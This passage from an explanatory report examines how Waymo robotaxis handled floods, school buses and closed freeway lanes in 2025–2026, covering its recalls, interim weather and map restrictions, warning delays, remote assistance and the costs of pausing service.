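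The ranking can be incomplete. If the developer hasn't decided whether blocking a lane is worse than crossing a solid line, the scheme gives no preference between stopping and turning round. An engineer can find that gap and fill it before the car reaches a flood, whereas a weighted sum always produces an answer, even in cases nobody has considered.

Under strict ranking, no amount of a lower-ranked fault can outweigh a higher-ranked one, so the car would block any amount of traffic to avoid water one centimetre above the limit. When the depth is uncertain and the score is the probability of deep water, even a one-in-a-million chance outranks a blocked road, and the car stops for every puddle. To prevent this, the developer has to set the score to zero below some probability, such as 1%, which brings back the 15 cm rule and its dependence on accurate sensing.

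### School buses and closed freeway lanes

Waymo hasn't said that it ranks its rules formally, but two of its other recalls involved cars that gave priority to the wrong thing. Those recalls are the closest public evidence of how well a targeted fix lasts. Waymo didn't disclose whether the fix in either case was a written rule, a retrained network or both.

The school-bus recall, 25E084, involved two sensible aims: staying stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, and not blocking priority vehicles such as buses. Waymo reports that the feature for not blocking other vehicles had been in earlier software without causing this problem, until the August 2025 release changed how the cars predicted what others would do. A rule for floods could likewise go wrong after an update to the depth estimate, even if nobody had changed the rule itself.

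The fix gave staying stopped priority over getting out of the way. Waymo decided to release it on 30 October 2025 and had installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Austin's school district counted five more incidents after Waymo reassured it about the updates in a letter of 5 November. Those five are weak evidence about whether the fix worked, because some cars did not have it yet. But The Washington Times (2025) reports that district officials pointed to at least three incidents after 17 November.

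The best-documented later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

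Here the rule about staying stopped may have been fine, but the car stopped following it because it was given a wrong answer. A car at a flood could also ask a person whether the water is too deep. Someone looking at a camera image of brown water at night could see the bottom no better than the car, though they might notice a half-submerged kerb.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus fix was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had completed the update. The timing alone doesn't establish that the fix did nothing. Waymo had rolled out the faulty release widely in mid-September 2025, about two months before it finished the fix, and the inquiry opened almost a year after the fix. Even if incidents had become only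 a quarter as frequent, more of them would have happened after the fix than before it. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). Later updates may have worked, but schools close in the summer, and a car can pass a bus without being cited.

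The freeway recall, 26E035, followed a similar course. In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo then updated the software on all its driverless cars between 16 and 29 June. The update helped cars recognize construction zones better, gave those zones more priority over other freeway hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. A fix for floods would probably need the same changes, except that cars would stop completely instead of slowing down.

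The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. Waymo's new recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways.

These eleven incidents are good evidence that the June update didn't solve the problem, but they don't show which part of the update fell short. The cars may have failed to recognise unfamiliar layouts of cones, or recognised them but given another hazard priority. The number of closed lanes the cars handled correctly is also unknown, so the update may have prevented many other incidents.

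Robotaxis pass school buses on most school days and construction zones on many freeway trips, so a weak fix for either shows up within weeks or months. They would encounter floods much less often, so a weak flood rule could go unnoticed until the next severe storm, and a season without one would be poor evidence that the rule worked.

### The final flood remedy

No amended version of the flood recall report, 26E026, appears to be public as of early December 2026. In its latest filing on this recall, the report of 6 May, Waymo wrote that it was still developing the final remedy. It left the field for the type of remedy blank, whereas the school-bus and freeway reports have "Software" there. The latest document on the recall is a letter of 11 May in which NHTSA asked for an amended report describing the remedy.

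Waymo was much quicker with the freeway recall. Its first report, from 17 June, promised software improvements in general terms, and an amended version gave the details on 2 July. Waymo has evidently changed something about how its cars handle floods, because CultureMap San Antonio described a later update that improved flood detection and navigation. But without an amended flood report, outsiders can't tell whether the cars now have a depth limit, a higher penalty for entering water or a retrained network.

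## Keeping cars away from floods with weather and map limits

The interim remedy for the flood recall changed when and where the cars could drive, without changing the driving software. An operator can make such a change within hours. It works regardless of which fault sent the San Antonio car into the creek, because a car that never reaches a flood doesn't have to detect the water, judge its depth or stop. But it works only if someone knows about the flood before the car gets there.

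### What an operator can change

The mildest measure is to take a road off the map. A route planner treats the streets as a network in which every stretch of road $e$ has a cost $c_e$, usually driving time, and it looks for the route $R$ with the lowest total:

$$\min_R \sum_{e \in R} c_e$$

An operator can block a stretch of road in the car's route planner, either permanently or only in bad weather, and passengers lose only the time the detour takes. The low-water crossings with the most rescues on San Antonio's list are obvious candidates. But a closure helps only where someone expects water, and flooding is harder to predict in places like Oak Street in San Francisco, where the water came out of manholes.

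A weather trigger limits driving when a forecast, warning or measurement passes a threshold. On 25 December 2025, Waymo paused its San Francisco service and told customers it was because of a National Weather Service flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. A warning means flooding is happening or about to happen. A flash flood watch means only that conditions favour it, so watches give more notice but more often end without a flood.

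An operator can also keep some cars at the depot. Halving the number of cars on the road would cut the number that encounter flooded streets by about half, though each remaining car would be just as likely to encounter one. Jeffrey Tumlin, former head of San Francisco's transport agency, wants regulators to ask how many driverless cars are reasonable for a given time of day, place and weather, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*.

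A full pause takes the remaining cars off the road once those already driving have parked. It has to include empty cars. The two Waymos that entered floodwater in San Antonio in April had no passengers, so refusing new rides alone would not have kept them out of it.

### The interim remedy of 20 April

Waymo wrote in its recall report to NHTSA that it had used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars out of additional conditions with an "elevated risk of encountering a flooded, higher-speed roadway". It applied both measures to all affected cars on the day of the flood. The word "additional" implies that Waymo already had some limits. A restriction might, for example, close every 40 mph road that crosses a creek while a flash flood warning is in force. Waymo hasn't published what triggers the restrictions, which roads they cover, or how long they last after the rain stops.

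The wording covers only faster roads, so a slow street that floods stays open unless Waymo closes it for another reason. The interim remedy also doesn't help a car that meets deep water on a fast road outside the restricted times or places. That car would presumably behave as the one in San Antonio did, since the remedy didn't change how it drives.

These limits could quite possibly have prevented the San Antonio incident. Two flash flood warnings covered the area that day, and Waymo had stopped driving in San Francisco because of a warning four months earlier. Yet the car was on the road, and WMMO reports that Waymo paused the city's service only after the flood had swept the car away. Waymo may have had no rule for stopping in San Antonio when a warning was issued, or its rule may have stopped rides but left empty cars on the road. The car may also have set out before the warnings. In the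 first two cases, Waymo could have made better use of the warnings. In the third, it needed an earlier warning or a faster way to get the car off the road.

### Atlanta, 20 May

A month later, a storm in Atlanta tested the interim remedy. More than 2 inches (5 cm) of rain fell during the afternoon rush hour, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that an unoccupied Waymo drove into a flooded road and got stuck. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage of a Waymo, probably the same one, in water almost up to its headlights. The car was stuck for roughly an hour, according to Carscoops. Waymo said it was the only car in the city that needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid".

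One of the others had a passenger, Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Her usual 20-minute commute took two and a half hours, and the car got stuck in water three times:

- It tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park. A customer service agent had to reverse it out.
- About 15 minutes later, near Morehouse College, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked and stopped. After 5 to 10 minutes it got out by itself.
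- Under a bridge near Mechanicsville, it took the right-hand lane, which had more water, while cars in the left-hand lane were getting through easily. An agent reversed it out again.

The app then estimated 54 minutes for roadside support. An Uber with a human driver collected her in about 20.

This is one passenger's account and doesn't say how deep the water was, but it fits poorly with Waymo's statement that the problem was specific to higher-speed roads. A church car park isn't a higher-speed road, and the street near the college may not be either. The second episode also differs from the defect in the recall, in which the car slows down after detecting water. A car that enters water at normal speed may not have detected it. If so, the recall described only part of the problem, and a remedy limited to fast roads would not have fixed the rest, even with perfect weather data.

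The first episode points to a different weakness, in the standard safe response of pulling over when a driverless car can't continue. The kerb and the car park may be the lowest places around. If the operator tells all its cars to stop at once, some could end up in the water, so it needs a map of high places to park as well as a map of roads to avoid.

Waymo said the storm was unpredicted and rapid, and that the flooding came before any flash flood advisory. It said the Weather Service's alerts are one of several inputs to its weather monitoring. Even with those inputs, Waymo did not get the cars off the road in time.

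Waymo paused its service in Atlanta and other cities. Transport Topics counted five cities, but Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* lists six: Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin. It attributes the pauses partly to forecasts of more heavy rain across the South. Service in Atlanta resumed on 27 May, a week after the storm.

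### Why a warning can come too late

Whether a pause works depends on a chain of delays. Measure time from the start of the heavy rain. Let $t_{\text{flood}}$ be the moment the water on a road gets too deep, $t_{\text{signal}}$ the moment the operator learns of the danger, $t_{\text{send}}$ the time it takes to decide and send an instruction, and $t_{\text{park}}$ the time a car already under way needs to reach a safe place. All cars are off the road in time only if

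$$t_{\text{signal}} + t_{\text{send}} + t_{\text{park}} < t_{\text{flood}}$$

Suppose an underpass floods after 30 minutes of rain, the operator needs 5 minutes to send the instruction, and the last car needs 15 minutes to park. These times and those of the signals below are invented.

| Signal | Arrives | Last car parked | Compared with the flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch issued 3 hours before the rain | −180 min | −160 min | 190 min early |
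| Rain gauge passes a threshold | 10 min | 30 min | just too late |
| Flash flood warning | 25 min | 45 min | 15 min late |

A map closure is faster than a pause because a car can change its route as soon as it receives the new map data, without parking first. In the example, closing the underpass based on the rain gauge's reading would take effect after 15 minutes, which is 15 minutes before the flood. But the operator would have to know which road to close, and couldn't tell that from a warning that covers half a county.

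If Waymo's account of Atlanta is right, the official alert came after the road flooded ($t_{\text{signal}} > t_{\text{flood}}$). Waymo would have needed a different signal, because no improvement in the later steps could have made that alert useful.

### San Francisco, 18 November

Waymo told reporters that it had tracked the storm in San Francisco for hours and scaled back operations before stopping service, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Waymo didn't say how many cars it had withdrawn, but those still on the road caused the traffic jams that Campbell reported for Engadget that day.

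Barmann reports that a Waymo was blocking a lane at Oak and Cole Streets at about 10:20. Around the same time, the passenger whose Waymo kept pulling over posted that he had been in it for an hour and a half, so his ride must have started at about 8:50. Barmann also reports that the app showed a notice that service had paused shortly after 11:00, at least 40 minutes after the blockage and more than two hours after that ride began. Service was still off at 15:00, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026).

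Waymo's cars had therefore been producing evidence of flooded streets well before the pause. A simple rule, such as pausing when five cars stop for water within ten minutes, might have paused service earlier. Waymo may have kept going because dozens of cars looking for places to park during a pause can also block streets.

The Atlanta and San Francisco robotaxis didn't all fail in the same way, though news reports grouped them together as stuck in floods.

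| Car | What it did | In deep water? |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, empty car | Drove into a flooded road and got stuck | Yes, probably almost up to the headlights |
| Atlanta, Knudsen's car | Entered water three times | Unknown depth |
| San Francisco, Oak and Cole | Stopped in front of the water | No |
| San Francisco, passenger's car | Pulled over more than ten times, last seen with water in front | No sign of it |
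| San Francisco, Bayshore and Industrial | Became disabled | Unknown |

None of the San Francisco cars in these accounts clearly drove into deep water. The reason may be better software, since Waymo had updated its flood detection after April, but it may also be the particular streets or the smaller fleet. The cars that stopped needed a full pause mainly so they wouldn't block traffic, while the empty car in Atlanta needed one to stay out of the water.

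Five days later, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service before the bad weather arrived. The pause began at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, and Waymo cited "severe atmospheric river forecasts, historic King Tides, and public safety advisories", according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). An atmospheric river is a long band of moist air that can bring heavy rain, and king tides are the highest tides of the year. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the pause was indefinite. Because it started so early, none of the delays in the inequality mattered. However, the cars could probably have provided at least one more day of service, because Mayor Daniel Lurie was advising residents to use that Monday for errands and holiday travel, and the tides would not peak until Tuesday and Wednesday.

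### Faster signals

Four sources could warn an operator sooner than an official alert, or more precisely.

Rain gauges respond first, but they measure rainfall, not the water on the road. The same downpour can flood one underpass and drain out of another, so the operator needs a separate rainfall threshold for each low place. The threshold should be based on earlier floods there, and it will be wrong if a drain is blocked.

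Sensors at low-water crossings measure the water directly. They are accurate enough, but a delay of a minute or two, as in New York's FloodNet, can matter. If the water rises by 1 cm a minute, a two-minute-old reading is 2 cm too low, and an operator that wants to close the road at 15 cm can close it when the reading reaches 13 cm. If the water rises by 10 cm a minute, the reading is 20 cm too low, which is more than the 15 cm limit. In a flash flood, the operator should close the road when the sensor first detects water or when the rain gauge upstream passes its threshold. Bexar County's roadside gauges could provide such readings for San Antonio, but Waymo hasn't said whether it uses them.

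Reports from other cars are a third source of warnings. Suppose a Waymo passes a dip in the road every 20 minutes and the dip stays flooded for three hours. If the cars don't share reports, about nine of them reach the water. If the first car's report closes the road for the fleet, only that car does. But the first car still arrives without warning and has to recognise the water, which the car near Morehouse College may not have done. A false report would also close a dry road for every car, so the operator might wait for a second report or ask a person to look at the images. Cutting the fleet in half makes this method less effective because the first report comes later on average.

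Urban flood forecasts combine predicted rain with the height of the ground and the capacity of the drains, to estimate which streets will flood. They can give hours of notice, and their usefulness depends on how often they are wrong. To see the trade-off, take a city with ten flood days a year and two possible triggers, again with invented numbers:

| Trigger | Flood days caught | False alarms | Days paused | Flood days with cars out |
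|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and cautious | 9 | 30 | 39 | 1 |
| Late and strict | 7 | 5 | 12 | 3 |

The cautious trigger keeps cars off the road on two more flood days but adds 27 days without service. It is the better choice only if having cars out on a flood day is more than 13.5 times as bad as losing a day of service. A more precise forecast changes this calculation because it lets the operator close ten streets for an afternoon instead of a city for a day. Waymo hasn't published how much notice its weather monitoring gives or how often it raises a false alarm.

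Rain-based signals miss floods that have other causes. King tides can flood a street on a dry day, though tide tables predict them long in advance. A burst water main can flood a street without warning.

### Remote staff and emergency officials

If a car still reaches the water, a person may be able to help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo's remote staff do not take control of a car but can suggest the safest action, after which the car typically proceeds. Knudsen, however, said that agents had to reverse her car out of the water. Both accounts may be accurate, since an agent could have proposed a path backwards that the car's software then followed, which would feel like remote driving to a passenger. Waymo could also have given its staff more control between the two reports.

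Volvo's manual recommends reversing out of water, but a car has to do this quickly. Knudsen's car stood near Morehouse College for 5 to 10 minutes. If the water had been rising by 2 cm a minute, it would have become 10 to 20 cm deeper in that time, enough to make a car lose its grip on a road that had been passable.

Help is also scarcest when a storm stops many cars at once. Moving the one Waymo on Fell Street in San Francisco took one and a half hours of staff time. At that rate, a team of ten would need three hours to clear twenty cars. In a similar case, a blackout on 20 December 2025 cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars were designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but Axios reports that some stood still for longer than usual and added to the gridlock.

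Public officials may know about a flood before the operator does, because people call them for rescue. At about 10:35 on 18 November, San Francisco's firefighters were rescuing two people from cars in floodwater while Waymo's service was still running. California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024 and effective July 2026, lets emergency officials send a company an electronic message that marks out an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area.

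Two minutes is short compared with the delays in the earlier example, but a car travels 1.3 km in that time at 25 mph and 2.1 km at 40 mph. If an official draws the zone tightly around a flooded underpass, a robotaxi may still drive into the underpass. A car inside the zone might also have to cross the water to leave, so some cars should be told to stay on high ground. And the power is useful only once an official knows about the flood and has time to send the message, and a dispatcher handling rescues may have more urgent things to do.

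Published accounts of the November storms describe Waymo stopping its service voluntarily, not on orders from officials. Before the second storm, the mayor said Waymo had agreed to pause (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

### What a pause costs

A pause of a few hours during a flash flood does little harm, because the streets are dangerous, traffic hardly moves, and officials may be asking people to stay at home. Longer pauses are harder to justify by flooding alone. If Atlanta's roads were flooded for six hours on 20 May, that was less than 4% of the week without service, although the forecast of more rain accounts for some of the rest. In San Antonio, Waymo had carried passengers for only about two months before the pause, which had lasted about five weeks by 25 May. The roads were surely passable for most of those five weeks. Such a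 long pause suggests that Waymo didn't yet trust its weather and map limits to keep the cars out of floods there, even though it had applied them on the first day.

Some passengers whose rides are cancelled travel anyway, which also reduces the safety gained from a pause. Knudsen finished her journey with a human driver, and human drivers often cross flooded roads too. A pause with a request to avoid travel, as in San Francisco on 23 November, prevents more of these journeys than a pause alone.

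Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, thinks pausing service is right only in the short term. His view makes sense in places with frequent storms. Tucson gets rain eight to ten times a month in July and August, so a rule that stopped the service for a day each time would shut it down for between a quarter and a third of those two months. With better gauges and forecasts, a company could narrow the rule and lose far fewer days.

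Even with weather and map limits, a car still needs its own judgement, because some floods aren't caused by weather. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how a car would respond to such a flood, for example one from a broken water main, and Waymo didn't answer. No forecast or flood warning would cover that street, so the first robotaxi to reach it would have to recognise the water and stop by itself.
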